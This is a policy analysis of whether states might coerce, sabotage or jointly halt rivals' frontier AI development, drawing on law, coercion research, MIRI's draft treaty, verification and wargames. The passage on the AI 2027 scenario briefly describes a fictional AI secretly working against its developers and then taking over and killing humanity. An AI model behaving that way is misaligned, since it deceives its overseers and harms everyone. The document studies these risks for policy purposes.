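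Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is much broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it would not prevent a human from ordering an attack on a data center. China's state news agency, Xinhua, described Xi's position more generally, saying he wanted AI to remain under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but the governments had given no details by 21 November, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

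The incident channel could help most after an accident, if the country responsible reports it before the other discovers it. A denial made after the victim has found the damage is much less convincing, because a saboteur would deny it too. Both sides also have to be willing to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

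### What the law forbids

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, except in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" or with authorization from the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. A government that fired missiles at a data center would have to claim self-defense. Many lawyers accept that a state may defend itself against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept the use of force against a threat that might arise months later. When Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defense, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Defenders of MAIM who call a bid for dominance an act of war need a much broader definition of self-defense than most states accept.

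The rules on cyberattacks are less settled. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an unofficial guide to the law, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force because it broke machines, but disagreed about whether it was grave enough to count as an armed attack. A cyberattack that deletes weights or ruins a training run breaks no machines, so it may not count even as a use of force.

States disagree about when an attack gives the victim the right to respond with force. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force give a state the right of self-defense, but the United States claims that right against any unlawful use of force. The United States could therefore believe it was entitled to bomb in response to a cyberattack that other governments considered well below the threshold of war.

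Once fighting begins, the law of armed conflict determines which targets are lawful. An attacker may hit something that contributes effectively to military action if destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A data center that runs military systems may qualify, and Iran made roughly this claim about Amazon's site in Bahrain. A data center that trains a commercial model probably does not qualify, unless the attacker has good evidence that the owner intends it for military use. The United States, unlike many states, also counts economic targets that sustain a war effort.

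Even when the target is lawful, an attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how much indirect harm counts, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its computer systems. They also disagree about whether the law protects data as an object.

The Charter's ban on threats could apply to red lines. The same court advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. By that standard, a government that threatened to bomb any data center above a stated compute limit would probably break the law by making the threat.

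## Can a leader make rivals stop by threatening them?

A leader might threaten its rivals even if the threat is illegal, because a successful threat could delay them without an attack. Demanding that a rival stop its AI work would be compellence, which is usually harder than deterrence.

### Why compellence is harder

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, traced the difficulty to who has to move first. To deter an attack, a state can lay a minefield and wait, but to compel a rival, it has to start something, such as a blockade, and keep it going until the rival gives way. It therefore needs a form of pressure that it can sustain and that it can end once the rival complies.

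The threat also needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that it doesn't need to. A leader with a seven-month lead can't wait long, and a rival could use up three of those months just by agreeing to talk.

A state that obeys a deterrent threat can claim it never meant to act, but one that obeys a compellent threat has to give way in public, which humiliates its leaders and may invite more demands. Schelling pointed out that a demand to move back a mile works only if the target believes nobody will then demand a second mile. The state making the threat can hardly prove this in advance unless it has a long record of keeping its word.

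### The record since 1918

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) provides the most direct evidence. Sechser collected 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something material and threatened force if it refused. He left out threats between states already at war and demands that were only implied. He counted a threat as a success if the target complied with the main substance of the demands, and as a failure if the target refused, even if the challenger then took what it wanted by force, as in Kuwait in 1991.

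Targets of threats complied fully in 87 cases, or 41%. Challengers succeeded 36% of the time when they outspent their targets on defense and 60% of the time when they spent less. American threats have succeeded less often than average. *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion, puts their success rate at 18%, 29% or 31%, depending on how one counts.

A weak state probably issues a threat only when it has good reason to expect success, while a strong one can risk demanding more, so these comparisons don't prove that strength makes threats fail. The cases are also a poor guide to rivalry between equals, because only 20 of the 242 pairs of states involved one major power threatening another.

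In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) suggested that one reason strong states' threats fail is that a target that gives in may gain a reputation for weakness, so it may resist even when it expects to lose. The challenger can make up for this by demanding less or offering something in return. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro think the target's reasoning may be simpler. A stronger challenger is more likely to carry out its threat, but also more likely to make another demand later. The target refuses because it doesn't expect compliance to make it safe.

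A survey of 1,028 Americans tested this with an imaginary dispute in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands controlled by Japan. When the scenario made China militarily stronger, people found its threats more believable and its promises less believable. They trusted its promises more if it had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam. A survey of ordinary citizens can't show how a government would decide, but the results fit Sechser's cases.

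### Do nuclear weapons help?

Some researchers think nuclear weapons make threats more effective even when nobody mentions the weapons. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, for example, reported in 2009 that states with a nuclear advantage tend to win crises more often. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann object in their chapter *Standoffs* that about 85% of the crises in the database behind such studies contain no coercive threat. The database lists the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, though the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviet Union.

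Sechser and Fuhrmann reanalyzed the 210 threats using a stricter test of success, which required the target to meet every demand without any use of force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and others 32%. The difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other factors. They argue that nuclear weapons are little use for seizing things, and that a challenger's stakes are rarely high enough to make a nuclear threat believable.

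A leader that saw superintelligence as a threat to its survival might have high enough stakes. But its rival could see the demand as a threat to survival, and China has nuclear weapons too. Two Soviet threats against China in 1969, when both states had nuclear weapons, offer a rough parallel. China refused to withdraw from a disputed island but agreed, after minor fighting, to the more modest demand that it negotiate over the border.

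### Libya, North Korea and Iran

Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons program in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq. The invasion may have frightened Muammar Qaddafi into the deal, but according to *When Do Threats Work?*, it also made him more afraid that the Americans and British would attack him even if he disarmed. They spent months reassuring him, partly by keeping people who might wreck a deal out of the talks. They also shared intelligence on the smuggling network that had supplied him, so he knew that confessing would tell them little they didn't already know.

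Eight years later, during an uprising, American and British aircraft helped to overthrow Qaddafi, and rebels killed him. The two governments could say they were protecting civilians and that the attack had nothing to do with the 2003 deal. But North Korean state media said the United States had persuaded Libya to "disarm itself and then swallowed it up by force", according to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of the same book.

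In 1994, after the United States considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors watched the frozen site for eight years. Meanwhile, North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb. The deal collapsed after American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment in 2002, and the country tested its first bomb in 2006. Even so, the freeze lasted longer than the four or five years of delay that an American official in 1964 expected from an attack on China's program.

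In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment. By then the Obama administration had separated the sanctions over Iran's nuclear program from those over its missiles and foreign policy, so Iran could expect some relief for a nuclear concession alone. President Trump abandoned the agreement and restored the sanctions in 2018, though inspectors had found that Iran was complying.

In spring 2025 Trump gave Iran about two months to reach a new nuclear agreement. American officials first talked of limiting enrichment, then demanded that it end completely, which Iran refused. Israel began bombing Iran two days before the next round of talks. The bombing stopped enrichment at the known plants, which the threat had not done, but by November 2026, even after a second war, Iran was still not cooperating fully with inspectors. Attacking during negotiations also makes any later promise of restraint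 harder to believe.

### What a leader could demand

The broadest demand is a *halt* to frontier AI development. *Coercion, Survival, and War* attributes some failures of coercion to demands too severe for the target to accept, and a rival that expects AI to decide its future could see a halt as too severe. "Halt" is also vague. Schelling thought the meaning of "stop" was fairly clear for a distinct activity such as spy flights, but not for one that is complex and hard to observe. A ban on training new models might or might not cover improving old ones or testing new algorithms.

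A *compute cap* is more precise, since it limits the number of chips a rival may use for one project. But because algorithms keep improving, the leader would have to lower the cap every year or so, and the rival would face the repeated demands it feared.

*Inspections* would help enforce either demand. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military AI overlap so much that monitoring would expose military and economic secrets. A rival that disclosed its data centers would also give the leader a list of targets. In 1998 Iraq, a far weaker state than China, defied an American and British threat meant to make it readmit weapons inspectors.

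### What it could threaten and offer

Cutting off chips fits Schelling's account best. He compared a blockade to a landlord turning off a tenant's water instead of dragging him out. A blockade hurts nobody on the first day, and the target decides how long it lasts. In 1945 President Truman stopped supplies to the French army, which depended on them completely, until it left a part of Italy it had occupied. China depends less on American chips than the French did on those supplies, and the United States already withholds its best chips, so it has less left to cut off.

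China might also doubt that the United States would lift its chip controls in return for a halt, because Washington has other reasons for them, including concern about China's military. Similarly, South Africa's white government refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1980s partly because it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if it signed.

Covert sabotage works poorly as a threat because the rival doesn't know who is behind it. A threat to bomb data centers is clearer but hard to believe until the bombing starts. If the leader then destroys most of the rival's chips, the rival has less to save by stopping its AI program.

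In return for compliance, the leader could offer money, chips, access to its best models or a promise not to interfere in the rival's affairs. China has most wanted chips, but selling them would work against a compute cap. Access to models running in the leader's data centers would avoid that problem, and the leader could withdraw it if the rival cheated. But the rival could use its access to distill the models, and might not want to depend on a service that its opponent can switch off.

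### Why a longer lead weakens the promise

Suppose a follower again rates its possible futures from 0, complete domination, to 1, everything it wants. Complying is worth 0.5 if the leader keeps its promise and 0.1 if it comes back with more demands. Defying the leader is worth 0.15 if the leader carries out its threat and 0.6 if it was bluffing. If *t* is the chance that the leader carries out the threat and *r* the chance that it keeps the promise, the follower complies when

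0.1 + 0.4*r* > 0.6 − 0.45*t*.

With a modest lead, *t* might be 60% and *r* 70%. Complying is then worth 0.38 and defying 0.33, so the follower complies. If the lead grows, *t* might rise to 80% while *r* falls to 20%. Complying is then worth 0.18 and defying 0.24, so the follower defies the leader even though the threat is more believable.

A one-sided halt raises the commitment problem again, because it makes the promise less believable every month. If a follower that is seven months behind stops for a year while the leader carries on, it ends up 19 months behind. It is then less able to resist a second demand, and it can foresee this before it agrees to the first.

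The follower will discount promised benefits for the same reason. In the example with the longer lead, it sees only a one-in-five chance of receiving them, so they would have to be worth more than 0.3 to change its mind. Benefits that the leader delivers in advance would need to be worth only a little more than 0.06.

### Could a rival pretend to comply?

North Korea froze one nuclear program under inspection while it worked on another in secret. An AI developer could similarly shut down its best-known data centers and move the work to smaller ones, or to chips that outsiders never counted.

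A threat could still delay a rival that only pretends to comply. If the rival's compute doubles every nine months, and it secretly keeps a fifth of it growing at the same rate, it reaches each level of compute about 21 months late. That is more than the 10 to 15 months the leader needed in the earlier example. If it keeps half, the delay is nine months, which is too short. But these figures assume that the rival used all its chips for frontier research before the halt. If it used only a fifth of them for research and the rest to serve customers, it could secretly keep that fifth and lose no time.

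A rival that stopped would have trouble proving it. In the 1990s Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programs and admitted inspectors, but it never told the whole truth about its past work. Saddam Hussein eventually concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions, and he stopped making concessions. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

### When a demand might work

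A leader would have a better chance with a narrow demand that it was also willing to obey. It could insist that, for one year, neither side use data centers above a certain size to run AI systems that do AI research without human oversight. The rival would keep its existing models, commercial services and competitive position. The leader could provide some benefits in advance and make one specific chip restriction depend only on this demand, so that the rival knew what it would gain by complying.

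The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows that limited terms can work even between nuclear powers. The United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, and promised not to invade the island. It also secretly offered to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* cites Russian archives suggesting that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was prepared to accept the no-invasion promise alone. But American aircraft could confirm the withdrawal by photographing the missiles as they left, whereas aerial photographs could not confirm that an AI system had stopped doing research.

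Shared fear of uncontrolled AI would help more than a stronger threat. A rival that accepts the warnings of Hendrycks and colleagues about losing control of AI has its own reason to slow down. In the example, this fear might lower the value of defying the leader without being punished from 0.6 to 0.45. A follower that was 90% sure the leader would keep its word would then comply without any threat, because complying would be worth 0.46. But a follower is unlikely to be that sure of a leader that keeps building AI while calling it too dangerous for others to build.

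A demand that a rival stop would be most believable while the lead is still small, because the leader would find it harder to exploit the rival's compliance. But the evidence of danger would also be weaker then, and the rival would have more hope of catching up.

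## Should one state or a coalition enforce a halt?

A rival has more reason to obey a demand to stop building AI if the country making the demand stops too. A *halt* here means a ban on frontier AI development that binds everyone, including the enforcer, which could be one powerful state or a coalition.

### Acting alone or together

A single state can move quickly and plan in secret, and no partner can veto its decision. If a state learns of a dangerous project three months before its completion, a coalition that needs four months to agree would act too late.

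A coalition can claim wider political and legal support than a single state, and its members can share intelligence. It can also control the supply of chips, which depends on TSMC in Taiwan and, as MIRI points out, on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States needs its allies' help to cut off that supply.

Some of these advantages depend on whether the enforcer also stops its own program. Speed, secrecy and control over chips help a state stop a rival whatever the state's motives. But if a coalition's leading member continues its own program, the coalition has little legitimacy and still looks like a bid for dominance. It would also get less intelligence, because a worried Chinese engineer has little reason to report a secret project to a country that is running a larger one.

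Enforcing a shared ban differs from attacking a rival to stay ahead, even if both use the same weapons, because a shared halt leaves the leader's lead unchanged while an attack that delays only the rival widens it. A leader can show which it intends by letting its rival inspect its data centers. A leader planning a "pivotal act" could not pass such an inspection, because it has to finish a very powerful AI before it can stop everyone else.

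A halt by one country alone wouldn't achieve much either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as low under a coordinated halt, but high if the United States seeks control over the world's AI or if states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. These are the judgments of two MIRI researchers who favor a halt, and the low rating assumes that governments have already accepted one. Forcing a halt on an unwilling power could be as dangerous as the alternatives.

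### From an article in TIME to a draft treaty

In a March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs. He wanted governments to track every GPU sold and cap the compute that anyone, including a military, could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He later said that this applied even to a nuclear power, but that he had not proposed nuclear strikes.

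Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that the theorist was asking people to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than a nuclear war his policy might cause. That is his position, and it follows if he is right that uncontrolled AI would kill everyone. One reader knew of no treaty that authorized force against a country that had neither joined it nor attacked a member. Another answered that treaties with clear limits and known penalties usually make fighting less likely.

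MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 sets out the idea in 15 articles. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ already used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. Smaller runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing models. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, into a monitored site. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the ban harder to check.

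The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. Enforcement would go through several steps:

- A member that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.
- The Council can send inspectors to the suspected site.
- If it finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions.
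- As a last resort, members can take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes.

A state using force would need credible evidence and would have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

Under the draft, the Council can act only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection or a finding against itself. But any member may take Protective Actions without prior approval, and the Council reviews them afterwards. The draft therefore sets rules for a coalition but leaves each member free to act alone. This keeps a veto from blocking action, but it also lets one government decide what counts as credible evidence.

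MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares such a coalition to the wartime alliance between the Soviet Union and the Western powers, who distrusted each other but feared Hitler more. Nuclear nonproliferation is a weaker parallel because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs, while a halt on AI would apply to the superpowers too. But wartime alliances tend to end when the threat does, and MIRI thinks a halt might have to last for decades.

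### Could middle powers do it?

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that could start without the United States or China. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world economic output and world population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions, but rich democracies alone would fall well short on population.

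Coalition members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and stop buying their AI services. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines, all members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with sanctions, and finally by cutting off all trade. In extreme cases they would treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defense. The hope is that one superpower eventually joins, leaving the other isolated.

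The coalition's greatest strength would be the chip supply chain, if the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan joined. Its money would matter much less. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that five American technology companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, far more than any such group could invest. Washington could also pressure members individually, including Taiwan, which depends on American protection. The proposal concedes that even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower that thought superintelligence was within reach.

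Forethought recommends nearly the opposite, advising middle powers to bargain for a share of the benefits in exchange for the help the United States needs to beat China. That makes sense for a country that mainly fears American domination, but it offers little to one that expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control, because a share of the benefits would then be worth nothing.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

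A coalition enforcing a shared ban could inspect its members' data centers, while a state acting alone against an unwilling rival would have to rely on satellites, spies and whatever the rival published. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys possible verification methods and assumes that key decision-makers are committed to cooperating.

Checks would start with a register of chips. New chips are fairly easy to track because few factories make them. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the hardware report to an international agency how much computation it does. Chips already in use are harder to find. MIRI's draft relies on sales records, compulsory declarations and intelligence to locate them, but estimates of the chips smuggled into China alone differ by more than a million, and a violator would need only a tiny fraction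 of that number.

Power and satellite monitoring would probably miss a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which draws only about 1.5 megawatts. At 40% of their top speed, those chips could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in 29 days.

Inspectors could visit a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, up to 20 times a year in each country. In the meantime, members could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. That would make it hard to remove a large cluster, but the site's operators could still delete files. Inspections would also miss any site that nobody suspected.

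The most serious gap is algorithmic progress. MIRI's draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued during a halt, a hidden cluster would become more dangerous even without more chips. The table shows how long such a cluster would take to match a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations at the start of the halt.

| Hidden H100 chips | At the start | After two years | After four years |
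|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 7 months | 23 days |
| 100 | 10 months | 33 days | 4 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 9 hours |

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer is thought to have cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. A discovery of that size would immediately reduce the five years in the table to about eight months.

This is why Scher and colleagues would reluctantly restrict research as well as chips. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to track many of them. The agreement would use interviews, employment checks and resident auditors, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. These measures might expose a large secret laboratory, but probably not three people testing an idea on a few chips.

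The Soviet Union's biological weapons program shows that even large treaty violations can be hard to detect without informants. In 1972, the Soviet government signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but it secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Western governments learned the program's true size only after senior scientists defected.

### The Baruch Plan

An early attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control failed before anyone had to enforce it. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with the uranium mines. The authority would inspect all countries, and no great power could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only after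 the controls were working.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and work out controls afterwards, and it insisted on keeping the veto. Under Baruch's plan, foreigners would have inspected Soviet industry while the United States was still the only country with the bomb. The Americans tested two more bombs in the Pacific within weeks of his speech, and the Soviet bomb program continued. A UN commission endorsed Baruch's plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

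Dean Acheson, who had overseen the report on which Baruch based his plan, thought the punishment clause only gave the Soviets a reason to refuse. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to choose between war and giving way, whatever the voting rules. MIRI's Protective Actions would leave states with the same choice.

The order of concessions matters for AI too. Simultaneous limits would avoid the worst fault of Baruch's plan, under which the United States would have given up its atomic bombs last, but they wouldn't make the two sides equal. MIRI counts the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of its proposed agreement, yet China could complain that a halt would leave the United States with better models and far more compute.

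### Disarming Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the great powers enforced disarmament in Iraq. The Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA and a UN commission, UNSCOM, carried out inspections, backed by sanctions and the threat of American bombing.

The inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear program and, by most accounts, destroyed more weapons than the war had. Iraq secretly destroyed other weapons without keeping adequate records, so the inspectors couldn't confirm that those weapons were gone.

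Holding the coalition together was harder. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the pressure on Iraq, while the United States wanted Saddam Hussein removed from power. In December 1998 the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, which supported Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies. Inspectors did not return for almost four years.

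MIRI's draft cites UNSCOM and the 1998 bombing as precedents for Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues say a precedent shows only that states can take such a step, not that it will succeed. The 1998 bombing, for example, deprived the coalition of its best source of information.

When inspections resumed in November 2002, inspectors found no active weapons programs and asked for more time. The United States and its partners invaded in March 2003 without the Security Council's explicit approval. A coalition had already disarmed Iraq, but the United States, its strongest member, went to war because it didn't believe Iraq had been disarmed. Iraq was also a defeated country without nuclear weapons, the easiest kind of state to enforce terms on.

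### Objections and replies

If the United States or China refuses to stop, there may be no acceptable way to enforce a halt. To avoid this, MIRI's plan would bring both in at the start, so that they would mostly be enforcing the ban on states with few chips. The plan offers no good solution if one of them leaves. A departing member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. A superpower that had decided to race would be very unlikely to comply. MIRI warns that if other members doubted they could stop that country's AI project, they might abandon the agreement and join the race.

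*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that force may not be necessary. Once leaders understand that a race endangers them all, the prospect of restarting it should be enough to deter them from breaking a halt. MIRI is less hopeful and expects some powerful actors to want superintelligence too badly to be deterred. The paper's argument works for governments that share the fear of a race, but those governments are also the least likely to cheat.

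A coalition might also serve as cover for its leader, as Iraq claimed UNSCOM did. To guard against this, MIRI's draft would give China and the United States the same information and the same veto, and would let a state facing inspection help choose the inspectors. These terms protect China from the United States fairly well, but they protect everyone else less, since the two powers would decide who may own large numbers of chips.

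Threats may lead governments to hide their programs, as the attack on Osirak did in Iraq. A government that fears an airstrike has good reason not to declare its data centers. MIRI's reply is that countries should benefit from joining. Members would get supervised access to the coalition's computers, while outsiders would be left with chips that wear out and become outdated. This could work on a country that wants AI for its economy, but a government that wants superintelligence for its own survival would gain more by hiding chips before the register existed.

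### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In their July 2026 appeal, employees of AI companies asked for something weaker than a halt. Their request was close to what Barnett and Scher call an *Off Switch*, the technical and legal means to stop AI development if governments decide to. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt a halt is necessary should want to be able to carry one out.

In September Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. Later that month President Trump vowed never to "stifle"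 AI, according to the Associated Press.

None of these appeals is a ban that one country could enforce on another. Amodei also regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger, so Beijing could read his proposal as a plan to slow down while staying ahead. The United States and China have a new dialogue on AI, but neither has accepted a limit on training. NUS Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* describes international efforts so far, including a new UN scientific panel, as mostly disjointed and reactive.

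The evaluators may be the most useful part, because they would learn how to tell from inside a laboratory what its computers are doing, and inspectors would need the same skill to monitor a halt. But the two companies that promised to admit evaluators are both American, and the Chinese government would have to trust the evaluators' findings.

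## What do scenarios and wargames suggest would happen?

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's AI program to slow it. Researchers have instead explored the decision in written scenarios and in wargames, where people play governments or companies and a referee decides what their actions achieve.

A wargame can turn up options that planners overlooked, and it shows what information players ask for and what pressures they feel. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, think games suit problems whose important factors nobody fully understands yet. Neither a game nor a scenario can show how likely an event is. A scenario can be unlikely even if every step in it is plausible. If it has ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, it has only an 11% chance of happening as written.

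### Theft before sabotage

The best-known scenario is AI 2027, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model to speed up DeepCent's research, and the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. But China has already moved much of its compute to a guarded site cut off from outside networks, so the attacks do little damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, and American officials later discuss physical strikes on Chinese data centers.

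That autumn, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest AI is working against them, with China about two months behind. The story then splits into two endings, neither of which includes the strikes. In one, the committee in charge decides that stopping is too risky, and the AI eventually takes over and wipes out humanity. In the other, the committee slows down, takes over compute from other American companies to stay ahead, builds a safer AI and reaches a settlement with China.

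The theft and the failed cyberattacks happen before the two endings diverge, so they don't determine which one follows. But the theft keeps the race close, and the committee carries on for that reason. Kokotajlo and his co-authors finished the catastrophic ending first, then wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending.

In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note to correct the common misunderstanding that it claimed to know when AGI would arrive. When it was published, 2027 was its single most likely year, and its median estimates were somewhat later. If AGI arrived later, both sides would have more time to harden their programs against sabotage, and a stolen model would have longer to go out of date.

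Theft was also one of the most common events in Intelligence Rising, a game in which players choose their own actions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with eight to 12 players. The teams typically represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team divides its research effort among AI projects and can take up to two other actions of any kind, openly or in secret. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

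Many players learned only near the end of the game that a rival had stolen their work. Late in the game, one side often led in AI and the other in hacking, so a single theft could erase the AI lead. This fits the earlier argument that China might rather copy American AI than damage it.

### The runner-up's last chance

Near the end of the game, players mostly turned from stealing to stopping a rival. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in "quite a few" games, the runner-up attacked the front-runner to keep it from achieving *radically transformative AI*, the game's term for AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. For example, China and Tencent might hack Alphabet together to halt its project or steal the result. Some conflicts grew into military ones, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons.

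The facilitators think the runner-up attacks because it has no guarantee that it will keep its independence once a rival has such a system, which is another instance of the commitment problem. They favor an agreement, made well in advance, that protects the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states. But in the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually cheated.

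Military conflict never improved the outcome in the games. It destroyed data centers, deprived both sides of researchers and safety work, and gave the survivors a reason to rush. The facilitators also found that a buildup of hacking power could be more destabilizing than a military buildup, because teams could hide it.

Taiwan mattered less than one might expect. In about a third of the most recent games, China moved against the island mainly to get compute, and it seized TSMC's factories. This set Western companies back significantly, but disruptions to the chip supply generally slowed AI development without stopping it.

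In almost every game, the facilitator offered the option of waiting to the team about to deploy radically transformative AI. No team delayed deployment because of immediate safety concerns, although many players knew about the risks and some games went better after teams had paused at an earlier stage. A leader that sabotaged its rivals to gain 12 months for safety might therefore spend them on getting further ahead.

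### What American officials might advise

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of Day After AGI exercises, which simulate one government's reaction to a crisis. RAND's Girven describes them as a way to bring structured feedback into a policy field that is still largely speculative.

In each exercise, 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the versions described here, they mostly play the American president's senior national security advisers. They discuss options prepared by their staffs, advise the president, and then do so again after a second briefing in which the crisis usually gets worse. The organizers write both briefings in advance, and no team plays China. An exercise can therefore show what Americans might recommend but not how China would respond.

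RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. Players first learn that China's leaders have approved a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for help. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage urged a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American progress. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

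All the players had the same facts, so their differences came from their beliefs about AI. But RAND did not assign those beliefs at random. People who expect a first-mover advantage may also be more hawkish in general, so the exercise can't show that the belief alone made them more aggressive.

The Cyber Surprise scenario came closer to a decision about sabotage. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's results, describes six sessions in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and sometimes former senior officials. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI called LING MAO, which finds and repairs software flaws so quickly that the United States is losing its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Within a week, cyberattacks hit American banking, manufacturing and telecommunications, as well as Taiwan, where a typhoon is approaching.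 The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but doesn't prove it.

Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared. Others suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it" and feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. Yet the players had no reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do, or even how far comparable American models had come.

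LING MAO's first effect in the story is defensive: it repairs China's own software. But the repairs also leave any rival that relies on the old flaws with limited time to use them. The scenario includes cyberattacks on the United States too, so it can't show whether players would have favored sabotage if China had only made the repairs. RAND later analyzed Cyber Surprise and four other scenarios in *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, which covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026.

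### Blaming the wrong attacker

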